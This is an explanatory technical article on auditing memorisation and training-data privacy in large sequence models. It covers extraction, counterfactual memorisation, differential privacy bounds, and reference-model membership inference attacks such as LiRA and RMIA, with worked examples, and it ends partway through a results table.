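# Auditing memorisation in large sequence models: measurement, false positives and what an audit can certify

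## What a memorisation audit measures

A memorisation audit tests how much a trained model retains about particular examples in its training data. Sequence models learn from long strings of text, program code, hospital records or DNA, and can continue a string when given its beginning. They mostly learn general patterns, but they also store some passages closely enough to repeat them. This matters to privacy regulators because a stored passage may contain someone's address or diagnosis, and to courts because it may be a chapter of a novel. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and expect judges to find a copy of a work inside a model only where extracting that work is straightforward.

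A model can produce the same words as a training document without having memorised them. For example, if a model continues "the United States of" with "America", that is no evidence that it memorised any particular document. An audit therefore has to separate what a model retains about one sequence from what it could have predicted without training on that sequence.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

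An autoregressive model predicts a sequence one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in a genome model, one or a few DNA letters. At each step, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule then picks one and appends it to the sequence, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable.

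An auditor need not let the model write freely. They can take a known passage, split it into a prefix and a suffix, and read off the probability that the model gives to each true suffix token. The product of these is the probability of the whole suffix:

P(suffix | prefix) = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × …

Suppose a hospital letter contains the sentence "The patient went home on the fourth of March". The prefix is "The patient went home on", and the four suffix tokens are "the", "fourth", "of" and "March". A model that was not trained on the letter might assign them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. Their product is 0.009, so the model would generate this exact suffix about nine times in a thousand attempts. A model trained on the letter might assign 0.9, 0.8, 0.99 and 0.9, for a product of about 0.64.

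Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, usually averaged over the sequence, so a good prediction means a low loss. With natural logarithms, the average loss in the example is 1.18 for the model that was not trained on the letter and 0.11 for the one that was. Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests, but does not prove, that a sequence was in that data. Loss can also be low for other reasons. For example, both models predict "of" well because English grammar makes it likely.

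The probability of a suffix is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the suffix gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that a model which gives each token in a 50-token suffix a 90% chance has only about a 0.5% chance of producing the whole suffix. A high probability for a long suffix is therefore much stronger evidence of memorisation than a high probability for a short one. An auditor who can see token probabilities can compute the suffix's probability in a single pass through the model, while one who sees only the generated text has to sample many times and count how often the suffix appears.

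### Membership, memorisation and extraction

Membership means that a sequence was in the training data. A developer can often check this by searching the data, but the search needs a rule for near-copies. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, treat near-duplicates as members, reasoning that the model has seen the content despite small changes. Memorisation means that the model's weights retain information about that particular sequence, beyond what general predictability explains. Extraction occurs when the sequence appears in the model's output, which depends on the prompt, the decoding rule and the number of attempts as well as on the weights.

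Extraction implies memorisation, once a comparison with unseen text has ruled out a lucky or easy match. Memorisation in turn implies membership, because a model can memorise only its training data. Neither inference holds in reverse. As Cooper and colleagues stress, failure to extract a passage is no evidence that it was absent from training, since models do not memorise everything and a given prompt does not elicit all memorised text.

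Writers define memorisation differently, which explains some disagreements about how much models memorise. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), writing for copyright lawyers in *The Files are in the Computer*, say that a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, by any means. They call it "extraction" when a user intentionally obtains such a copy, and "regurgitation" when the model outputs one, whatever the user intended. Their definition of memorisation is narrower than the statistical one, which also covers a model that is measurably more confident about a record because it trained on it. A model may be more confident about a patient's record in this way and still be unable to reproduce a line of it. A copyright court would then find no copy, but the added confidence may be enough to reveal that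 the person was a patient.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition that is easier to apply. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it under greedy decoding when given a k-token prefix that precedes it in the training data. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable. A string can meet this definition even if the model would have produced it without ever seeing it.

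### The counterfactual definition

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, put that question into the definition itself. For a training example x,

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

The averages are over random subsets of the training data and the randomness of training. Performance can be any measure of how well the model predicts x. If we use the average log-probability per token, and pretend that one model of each kind is enough, the hospital letter scores −0.11 − (−1.18) = 1.07. Nearly half of the difference comes from "fourth" and almost none from "of", as one would want.

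To estimate the quantity, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models had therefore trained on any given document and 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used for every document in a collection. They measured performance as the share of tokens a model predicted correctly. The estimate was 0.65 for a news release in capital letters and about 0.04 for each of two stock-option notices. The notices followed a template that recurs with different company names, so a model trained on other copies could predict most of the text. Estimates were also low for the hardest documents, since even the models trained on them had failed to learn them.

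Counterfactual memorisation, which compares how well models predict a sequence when trained with and without it, is the ideal that practical audits approximate. It corrects for the predictability of the exact sequence under test, whereas baselines that need less compute substitute other text or a differently trained model. However, it describes what a training procedure tends to do, while an auditor usually has one finished model. It also removes only one copy at a time, so a passage that appears in a thousand documents scores near zero even if the model can recite it. The measure therefore suits a person asking whether their record made a difference, but not a publisher whose article was copied all over the web.

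The main obstacle to measuring memorisation by retraining is the compute it takes. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, removed one prefix–suffix pair at a time and retrained a model of only 124 million parameters, so testing 50 pairs took 50 training runs for each random seed. Training on random subsets of the data avoids a separate run for each example but still requires hundreds of models, and nobody will train a large commercial model hundreds of times to audit it.

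So auditors measure the first term on the model they have and estimate the second. Some use reference models, trained on similar data with or without the example. Others score comparable text that the model cannot have seen. Tiwari and colleagues use only the target model, dividing the probability of a suffix after its own prefix by its average probability after many unrelated prefixes. On the largest Llama and OPT models they tested (both families have public weights), between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria would label memorised appeared to be merely common. On one small model, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with the counterfactual score across their 50 pairs. That is reasonable support for the method, but the exact percentages for large models are less reliable than the general finding that earlier criteria overcount memorisation.

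### The parts of an audit

Every audit fixes six things, even if its report doesn't state them. All six appear in Carlini and colleagues' experiment on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection.

| Part | What the auditor decides | In the GPT-Neo experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | What they can see and change | Generated text, plus the full training set |
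| Tested sequences | Which examples to try | Samples from the Pile, with repeated text deliberately over-represented |
| Score | What to measure on each | Whether the model reproduces the next 50 tokens |
| Baseline | What an untrained-on sequence would score | GPT-2, a model trained on other web text, given the same prompts |
| Threshold | How high a score counts | An exact match |
| Claim | What follows | Larger models memorise more, and do not merely predict better |

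The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed 40% of the sequences, while a GPT-2 of similar size completed about 6%. Easily predicted text therefore doesn't explain most of the 40%. GPT-2 is an imperfect baseline, though, because it was also trained on web text, which may have included some of the same passages. The 40% is also not an estimate of how much of the Pile GPT-Neo memorised, because the sample favours text that occurs many times. Changing any row of the table would change the figure.

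### Counting right and wrong answers

Many audits use a membership inference attack, a test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given sequence was in its training data. The attack gives each sequence a score, such as the negative of its loss, and flags those above a threshold. Suppose an auditor tries one on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
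| Flagged | 60 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 940 | 990 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, here 60 in 1,000, or 6%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags, here 1%. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives a curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

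An attack's average accuracy can hide whether it identifies anyone reliably. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Their average accuracy is identical, but only the first exposes anyone. Average accuracy can also make a real attack look more effective than it is. On an image classifier, thresholding the loss reached 60% accuracy. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time, and its true-positive rate was zero at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, which makes sense when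 a positive result amounts to an accusation.

### Differential privacy: a ceiling and a floor

Differential privacy makes the same with-and-without comparison, but as a guarantee about the training process. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and let A be the randomised process that turns a dataset into a model. In the definition that Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, use, A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set E of possible outcomes,

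Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Including one person's record in the training data can multiply the probability of any given observation about the finished model by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. At ε = 0 (and δ = 0), the record has no influence. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000, which is a weak worst-case guarantee. Developers still accept such values because strong guarantees reduce accuracy. In results that Modi and colleagues cite for a standard image benchmark, the best privately trained model reached 60% accuracy at an ε of about 1, and passing 80% required an ε of about 8. Models trained without privacy protection exceed 99%.

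An attack tests the inequality. If E is the event that the attack flags a certain record, then, ignoring δ, the attack's TPR can be at most e^ε times its FPR. The attack in the table flagged members six times as often as non-members, so if the training records were chosen at random, ε is at least ln 6, or about 1.8, before allowing for sampling error. A proof gives an upper bound on the privacy loss, and a successful attack gives a lower bound.

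The two bounds can be far apart. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) attributes a wide gap in its experiments partly to attacks that could not see the gradients (the adjustments that each example causes during training), and partly to slack in both the proof and the audit method. Sometimes the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, which means something is wrong. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that a subtle programming bug can silently invalidate a proved guarantee, and an attack is one way to catch it.

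A low lower bound on privacy loss is harder to interpret than a high one. Modi and colleagues added a filter that discards suspicious examples during private training. A broad set of existing attacks then gave a lower bound close to zero, but the proved upper bound did not change. They leave open whether the filter reduced the true privacy loss or only defeated the attacks.

### Who audits, and with what access

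Developers have the most access and control. They hold the training data, the intermediate versions of the model and the gradients, and they can retrain the model or plant canaries, which are artificial records whose later recovery they measure. But their release reports mostly give a simpler figure, the rate at which the model exactly completes a passage from its training data when given the beginning. Cooper and colleagues describe this as the standard metric.

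Outside researchers depend on what a developer publishes. With open weights, they can compute token probabilities and gradients, but they often have to infer what the training data contained. A few models come with a public training corpus, which removes that uncertainty. With a closed commercial model, researchers may see only generated text. If a filter blocks verbatim copies, the audit tests the model and the filter together.

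European privacy regulators mainly judge evidence that developers bring them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the EU's national data protection authorities. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining those data from it, by any means reasonably likely to be used, is insignificant. The required testing depends on who has access to the model, so a public model may need more than one open only to a company's employees. The EDPB also says that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, asks for documentation that in most cases includes attack results. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) adds that a quick prompt test can establish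 memorisation but cannot rule it out.

The CNIL is also developing PANAME, a shared software library for such tests, with France's cybersecurity agency and public research bodies, and planned to publish it in autumn 2026. The form for volunteer testers in CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) provides a reasonable list of the kinds of access an audit can involve. In it, the CNIL asks whether the library could access a model's outputs, raw token scores, loss or last-layer gradients, and whether the tester could supply reference models, or what would prevent it.

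Litigants work with public access or with whatever a court orders the other side to disclose, and their opponents contest the method as well as the result. The legal news service Mealey's reported in *Authors* (2026) that in August 2026 a group of authors in California defended an expert who had used one language model to test another and concluded that the tested model memorises the authors' "styles and works". An auditor can check a work against a baseline because it is a sequence, but none of the scores described above would measure whether a model had memorised a style, which is not a sequence.

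## Calibrating membership attacks with reference models

The simplest membership attack flags the text that the target model predicts best, but much of that text is just easy to predict. For example, a model might give the confidentiality notice at the foot of an office email an average loss of about 0.5, and a paragraph from a hospital letter about one patient's allergic reaction an average loss of about 2.9, whether or not it trained on either. Any threshold that flags the letter will then flag the notice too.

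Difficulty calibration corrects for this by comparing the target model's loss on a sequence with a reference model's loss on it. If a reference model that never trained on the notice also gives it a loss of 0.5, the target's low loss is no evidence of membership. The attacks below differ mainly in how many reference models they need and how they use those models' scores.

### Subtracting the base model

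Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It leaves the auditor with a free reference, the model as it stood beforehand. The tuned-minus-pretrained score is

score(x) = log P(x | tuned model) − log P(x | base model)

If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its letters and the loss on one of them falls from 3.2 to 2.6 per token, that letter's score is 0.6. On a similar letter that the hospital kept out of training, the loss falls from 3.3 to 2.8, a score of 0.5, because the model has learned how such letters usually go. Only about 0.1 of the 0.6 therefore comes from training on that particular letter. Comparing with the base model corrects for the letter's difficulty, but the auditor still needs unseen letters of the same kind to correct for what fine-tuning taught in general. The score also misses anything the base model had already memorised,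 so an auditor can use it to study what fine-tuning added but not to establish everything the finished model retains.

Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, used this kind of reference on ConTextTab, a model that fills in a missing value in a table row after reading some example rows. They fine-tuned it on ten tasks, such as predicting prices or ratings, and then tested whether it had memorised the rows. As examples, they gave it copies of the tested row, each paired with a different candidate answer, so that it could not work out the answer from them. They averaged the loss over 48 variations of this set-up.

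The fine-tuned model still made sensible predictions in 530 runs. Raw loss flagged 241 of those runs as leaking, and 11 were still flagged after comparison with the base model. Capano and Böhler attribute the other 230 to rows that the base model could already predict.

That drop probably overstates the effect of the reference model. A run counted as a raw leak if the attack caught at least 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is what random guessing achieves, and 45% of the runs passed. The calibrated criterion required a gain of ten percentage points over the base model. Some of the 230 would presumably have failed a stricter cut-off even without a reference model. Either way, the raw flags were almost no evidence of leakage. The calibrated signal was moderate, with an AUC of at most 0.67, even though Capano and Böhler had designed the fine-tuning to cause memorisation,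 with up to 500 passes over fixed examples. Under more realistic training on all ten tasks together, the number of tasks with a detectable signal fell from five to one.

A single reference model also doesn't show how large a difference chance alone would produce. A difference of 0.1 could be several times the normal variation between two training runs, or a fraction of it.

### LiRA, step by step

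The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced, estimates that variation by training many references. The auditor proceeds as follows.

1. Gather a pool of sequences twice the size of the target's training set. Train each reference on a random half of the pool, using the target's architecture and training recipe. About half of the references will have trained on any given sequence x.
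2. Compute each reference's loss on x, and sort the losses into two groups: those from models trained with x and those from models trained without it.
3. Fit a normal (bell-shaped) curve to each group by taking its mean and standard deviation. Call the curves p_in and p_out.
4. Compute the target's loss on x, call it s, and divide the height of one curve at s by the height of the other:

   Λ(x) = p_in(s) / p_out(s)

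5. Flag x if Λ(x) exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually set it with the target's own labelled data, which, as Jebreel et al. (2026) object, an outside attacker doesn't have.

Here is the calculation for the two texts above, with invented numbers:

| | Hospital letter | Confidentiality notice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of references trained with it | mean 2.90, s.d. 0.05 | mean 0.50, s.d. 0.05 |
| Loss of references trained without it | mean 3.00, s.d. 0.05 | mean 0.52, s.d. 0.05 |
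| Target's loss | 2.88 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood ratio | 16.4 | 1.08 |

The target's loss on the letter is 0.4 standard deviations below the mean of the models trained with it, and 2.4 below the mean of those trained without it. The height of a normal curve falls as e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Because the two curves are equally wide, the likelihood ratio is e^((2.4² − 0.4²)/2) = e^2.8, or about 16. For the notice, the two curves almost coincide, so the ratio is close to 1. LiRA therefore ranks the letter far ahead of the notice, whereas raw loss would have ranked the notice as more likely to be a member. The probability that the letter is a member also depends on how many of the candidate letters were in the training data, so a ratio of 16 does not by itself make membership probable.

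The attack needs many reference models because the ratio is very sensitive to the widths of the curves. If the auditor had estimated both standard deviations at 0.03 instead of 0.05, the letter's ratio would have been about 2,400. An error of that size is common with only four models in a group, because the standard error of the estimated width is then about 40%, compared with about 9% for 64 models.

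Sometimes the auditor has no models trained with x, for example because a complainant brings a letter after the reference models have been trained. The offline version of LiRA uses only models trained without x and measures how unusual the target model's loss on x would be among them. About 0.8% of such models would have a loss of 2.88 or lower on the letter.

### RMIA

The robust membership inference attack (RMIA), which Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri introduced in 2024, uses other text as well as other models. The auditor first computes how much more probable x is under the target than under the references on average, then does the same for a large set of ordinary sequences z from the same kind of data. The score is the share of those sequences that x beats by a factor of at least γ:

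score(x) = share of z for which [P(x | target) / P(x)] ÷ [P(z | target) / P(z)] ≥ γ

Here P(x) and P(z) are averages over the references, and γ is 1 or slightly more. In the hospital sentence from the previous section, the suffix had a probability of 0.64 under the model trained on it and 0.009 under the model not trained on it, a ratio of 71. If γ is 1 and the ratio is below 71 for 990 out of 1,000 comparison sentences, the score is 0.99.

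If the target predicts all text better than the references do, the ratios for other text z rise along with the ratio for x, so dividing by them removes that general advantage. RMIA also doesn't estimate the width of a separate curve for each sequence, which is probably why it works with fewer references.

However, its score can take only about as many values as there are comparison sequences. With 10,000 sequences, an auditor cannot set a threshold for a false-positive rate much below one in 10,000. Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, add that the original advice was to use a comparison set about a tenth the size of the training set, which for a large language model is an enormous amount of text.

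### InfoRMIA and single tokens

Tao and Shokri's attack, InfoRMIA, replaces RMIA's count with an average. It measures how far the log-ratio for x exceeds the mean log-ratio for the comparison sequences. The score is continuous, so it needs fewer comparison sequences and no γ. They report that InfoRMIA outperforms RMIA on tabular, image and text data.

They then apply it to each token separately. At every position, the true token takes the place of x, and the rest of the model's vocabulary takes the place of the comparison set. The score for a token becomes

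log [P(x | target) / P(x)] + D(P ‖ P_target)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the references' average prediction at that position with the target's. Applied to the four tokens of the hospital sentence, and assuming that the wrong tokens lose probability in proportion, the formula gives:

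| Token | Average reference probability | Target probability | Log-ratio | InfoRMIA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 1.10 |
| fourth | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.08 | 3.23 |
| of | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| March | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.50 | 2.87 |

Nearly all of the signal is in the date, which is also the private part. In real text, the signal often comes from tokens that are not private. Tao and Shokri fine-tuned GPT-2 models on a dataset that marks which tokens are private, and found only a weak correlation between a sequence's overall score and the scores of its private tokens. In the sequences with the highest overall scores, the memorised tokens were mostly not private. An audit that reports only one score per document can therefore overstate or miss the privacy risk in a letter.

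The token-level version also requires the user to know which tokens are sensitive. It needs no comparison text, but it still needs reference models to supply the average prediction. The divergence term grows whenever the target's predictions differ from the references', so a token can score above zero even when the target gives it less probability than the references do. An auditor would therefore do well to look at the log-ratio separately.

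### What a strong attack achieves on language models

Until 2025, nobody had run a strong reference-based attack on language models pre-trained at close to a realistic scale. When attacks that used little compute failed, it was unclear whether the attacks were weak or the models leaked little about their training data. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). The text came from C4, a public collection of web pages, and the largest training sets held about 50 million sequences. Most attacks used 128 reference models, about 64 of which had trained on any given sequence.

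In the main experiment, each model trained for one epoch, a single pass through its data. The amount of data followed the Chinchilla scaling law of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training sequences | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
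| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat chance at every size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Two bell curves of equal width give an AUC of 0.7 when their means are about three-quarters of a standard deviation apart, so for a typical sequence, the losses of models trained with it overlap heavily with those of models trained without it.

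The figures don't follow a clear trend with model size. Hayes and colleagues had expected them to be roughly flat, since data and parameters grew together, and suggest that small differences between training runs or the choice of scaling law might explain the dips. In another experiment, which used quite different learning rates, the 140-million-parameter model scored only 0.573 after one epoch, so training details can shift the result by as much as the differences between model sizes in the table. The table therefore isn't good evidence that 489-million-parameter models are especially private.

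When Hayes and colleagues held the training set at about 8.3 million sequences and varied only model size, the attack's true-positive rate rose steadily with size. Larger models have more capacity per sequence. But shrinking the training set did not always help the attack. For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million sequences and fell below 0.7 with far fewer or far more.

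Repeating the training data had the largest effect on the attack's success. When Hayes and colleagues trained the 44-million-parameter model for two epochs on half the data, keeping the total number of tokens the same, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Ten epochs raised the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. With a training set of only about 500,000 sequences, the AUC for the same architecture rose from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.864 after two, and the attack was almost perfect after thirteen. Those conditions are closer to fine-tuning than to pre-training, so a low AUC for a base model is weak evidence that a version fine-tuned on a small set of patient letters would resist the attack. Duplicates within the collection had little effect on average, since removing near-duplicates, about 4% of C4, changed the AUC only from 0.683 to 0.680.

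Some training sequences were much easier to detect than others. The easiest tended to be longer, contain rarer words and appear late in training. The effect of appearing late may partly explain why verdicts on individual sequences were unstable. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same data, changing only the order. The AUC stayed at about 0.75, but at a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips.

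All of these models are very small by commercial standards, and they were trained on web text rather than patient data. But the results show that weak attacks fail partly because of their own limits, since a strong attack finds a real signal that they miss, and partly because that signal is small on average in ordinary one-epoch pre-training.

### Detected members are rarely extractable

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the success of a membership attack on a sequence and how easily the sequence could be extracted. They took the 1,000 sequences with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model, of which 713 were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and computed the probability of the next 50. The highest probability was about 0.7%, and for most sequences, members and non-members alike, the probability was below 10^−43.

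LiRA measures how much training on a sequence changed its loss relative to normal variation, while extraction depends on how low the loss itself is. In the Gaussian example, training on the hospital letter lowered its mean loss from 3.00 to 2.90, a drop of two standard deviations, which is easy to detect. But 50 tokens at a loss of 2.90 each have a joint probability of e^−145, so the model would almost never generate the passage.

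This experiment is weak evidence about larger models, though. A small model that has seen each sequence once can reproduce almost nothing, so the extraction results barely vary in any meaningful way, and a correlation with membership scores is hard to find. Larger models do recite passages they have seen many times, and the two measures may agree more often there. The experiment does show that an auditor cannot use a membership score in place of an extraction test.

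### What references cost

Training N reference models costs N times as much as training the target if they all share its size and training recipe. Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA with 128 reference models, so a developer who spent $1 million training a model would need $128 million to audit it this way.

The last references add little. Hayes and colleagues increased the number of references trained with each example from 1 to 256, matched by as many trained without it. Going from 1 to 8 raised the AUC by 13%, going from 8 to 64 by another 8%, and doubling from 128 to 256 by 0.2%. RMIA does better than LiRA with a modest number of references and worse with many:

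| References trained with / without each example | Cost, as a multiple of the target's training | AUC of LiRA | AUC of RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 | 8 | 0.594 | 0.643 |
| 64 / 64 | 128 | 0.678 | 0.658 |

An auditor who can train only eight reference models should use RMIA, and would reach an AUC of 0.643. Training sixteen times as many and switching to LiRA raises that only to 0.678. The extra models are easier to justify if false positives have to be very rare, because LiRA kept its lead over RMIA in that setting even with a bigger comparison set. RMIA's ranking therefore depends on the number of references, although Tao and Shokri call it the state of the art before their own attack.

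An auditor can use one set of reference models to test every sequence in the pool, as with Zhang and colleagues' 400 models. In a research setting, each model can also serve as the target, with the others as its references, so 128 training runs yield 128 audits. An auditor with one finished commercial model can still reuse the references across sequences, but has only one target to audit.

Smaller reference models take less compute to train. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a reference model with a tenth of the target's parameters, trained on a tenth as many tokens, needs about a hundredth of the compute. A full set of 128 would then need about 1.28 times the compute used to train the target, but the reference models would no longer match the target in size or amount of training data.

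### When the references do not match

LiRA assumes that the references differ from the target only by chance and by which examples they trained on. Suppose the references in the Gaussian example had trained for less time than the target, so that all their losses were 0.1 higher. The curves for the hospital letter would centre on 3.00 for models trained with it and 3.10 for models trained without it. A target that had never trained on the letter would give it a loss of 3.00, and the ratio would be e², or about 7.4 in favour of membership. If the references had trained for longer than the target and their losses were 0.1 lower, a target that had trained on the letter would get a ratio of about 0.14.

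An error that is the same for all text is fairly easy to correct. The auditor can set the threshold on sequences that the target certainly did not train on, or use RMIA, where a uniform advantage roughly cancels. A mismatch that affects some kinds of text more than others is harder to correct. If the target trained on a million hospital letters and the references on general web pages, the target will predict every hospital letter better than the references do, including letters it did not train on. A threshold set on web pages would flag them all. This would show that the model trained on hospital letters, which may be worth knowing, but not whether a particular patient's letter was among them.

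Differences in architecture cause other errors. A larger target usually memorises more, so smaller reference models put the two curves too close together. If the models split text into different tokens, their average losses per token are in different units, and the auditor has to convert them to loss per character before comparing them.

The number of training epochs also matters. If every sequence had the same gap between its curves, the AUCs for the 44-million-parameter model would correspond to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations after one epoch and 0.9 after two. If the target was trained for two epochs and the references for only one, the references would therefore place the members' curve less than half as far from the non-members' curve as it should be.

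The reference models may also have trained on the tested sequence without the auditor's knowledge, as GPT-2 may have done in the GPT-Neo experiment. The audit can then miss a real member.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by training reference models with its own recipe. An outsider usually cannot, because commercial developers rarely disclose their full training data. Capano and Böhler note that reference models do not give reliable limits on false positives when the training data is unknown. Hayes and colleagues had matching reference models in all their experiments, so their AUCs are closer to an upper limit for outsiders than to an estimate of what an outsider would achieve. They describe the results as an upper bound on weaker attacks, but this is an empirical finding about LiRA, and a better attack could exceed it.

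### Cheaper substitutes

Several attacks use no reference model and estimate a sequence's difficulty from the text itself. One compares the loss with how well an ordinary file-compression program shrinks the passage. Another compares it with the loss on slightly altered versions of the passage, and a third looks only at the least probable tokens. These attacks need very little computation, but Tao and Shokri cite a benchmark on which all of them performed poorly against pre-trained language models. Some papers report much better results, with AUCs of around 0.8, because their non-members were newer than their members and an attack could succeed by telling old text from new.

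An auditor with the model's weights can measure more than loss. They can compute the gradient that an example produces, on the theory that a model has little left to learn from text it has already fitted. They can also perturb the weights, or fine-tune the model on related text, and measure how the loss on the example changes. Hayes and colleagues place fine-tuning attacks among the weaker, brittle methods. These additional signals still need calibration, because easy text distorts them in much the same way as it distorts the loss. For example, the gradient at the model's output for each token equals the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the true token's probability. If a model gives "of" a probability of 0.99 after "the fourth", that gradient is close to zero whether or not the model trained on the sentence.

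Internal information is more promising for predicting which training records are exposed than for testing membership directly. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives an exact formula for linear models that splits a record's exposure into its remaining loss and its leverage. Leverage measures how unusual a record is within the data, and so how strongly it pulls the fitted model towards itself. For example, the record of a patient with a rare combination of diagnoses has higher leverage than the record of a routine check-up. The exact formula does not apply to large language models, because their outputs are not linear in their weights. But with even an approximate ranking, a developer on a small budget could train a handful of reference models and use them to test the few thousand most unusual records first.

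## Thresholds, base rates and repeatability

Even a membership attack that scores records well can flag mostly non-members if few of the tested records are members or if the threshold does not suit the model under test.

### Precision depends on the base rate

Precision is the share of flagged records that are members. Suppose an auditor runs an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1% on 10,000 hospital letters.

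| | Half are members | One in a hundred is a member |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 10% of 5,000 = 500 | 10% of 100 = 10 |
| Non-members flagged | 1% of 5,000 = 50 | 1% of 9,900 = 99 |
| Precision | 500 / 550 = 91% | 10 / 109 = 9% |

If π is the base rate, the share of tested records that are members, then

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

The calculation is easier in odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 10 here. With one member in a hundred, the odds go from 1:99 to 10:99. Reaching 90% precision at that base rate requires a TPR 891 times the FPR, so an attack that identifies 10% of members would need an FPR of about 0.011% or lower. A single likelihood ratio multiplies the odds in the same way, so the hospital letter with a LiRA ratio of 16 would have only about a 14% chance of being a member if one letter in a hundred was.

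Researchers usually test attacks on pools in which half of the records are members, which makes precision look high. Hayes and colleagues used such a pool, and 713 of their 1,000 top-scoring sequences were members, a precision of about 71%. If only one sequence in ten had been a member, precision at the same threshold would have been about 22%. At one in a hundred, it would have been about 2%.

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, recommend assuming a base rate of 10% or less, because training members are usually a small part of a larger population. That range suits someone checking a list of a city's residents against a hospital's model, but it is too low for a publisher checking its own back catalogue when a web crawler has probably collected most of it.

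The number of flagged records is rarely enough to determine the base rate. In the right-hand column of the table, the attack flags 109 letters, but an attack with an FPR of 1.09% would flag the same number if none of the letters were members.

### Setting the threshold on other models

To hold the FPR at 1%, an auditor sets the threshold at a score that only 1% of known non-members exceed. A developer can use non-members' scores on the target model itself, but an outsider has to set the threshold on reference models and hope that it carries over to the target. An auditor estimating ε can instead look for the threshold that gives the strongest bound.

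Jebreel and colleagues tested how well a threshold chosen using other models works on a target model. They trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 photo collection, and treated each one in turn as the target. They set its threshold at the median of the other 255 models' thresholds for a target false-positive rate of 0.001%. They did this for each of three training recipes. The original LiRA recipe makes models much more confident on training images than on new ones. The regularised recipe counteracts this, for example by distorting the images during training, and the third recipe also starts from a model pre-trained on other photos. Neither change reduced accuracy on new images.

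| Training recipe | TPR | Achieved FPR | Precision if 50% are members | If 10% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.99% | 0.002% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Regularised | 0.22% | 0.033% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Regularised and pre-trained | 0.08% | 0.017% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
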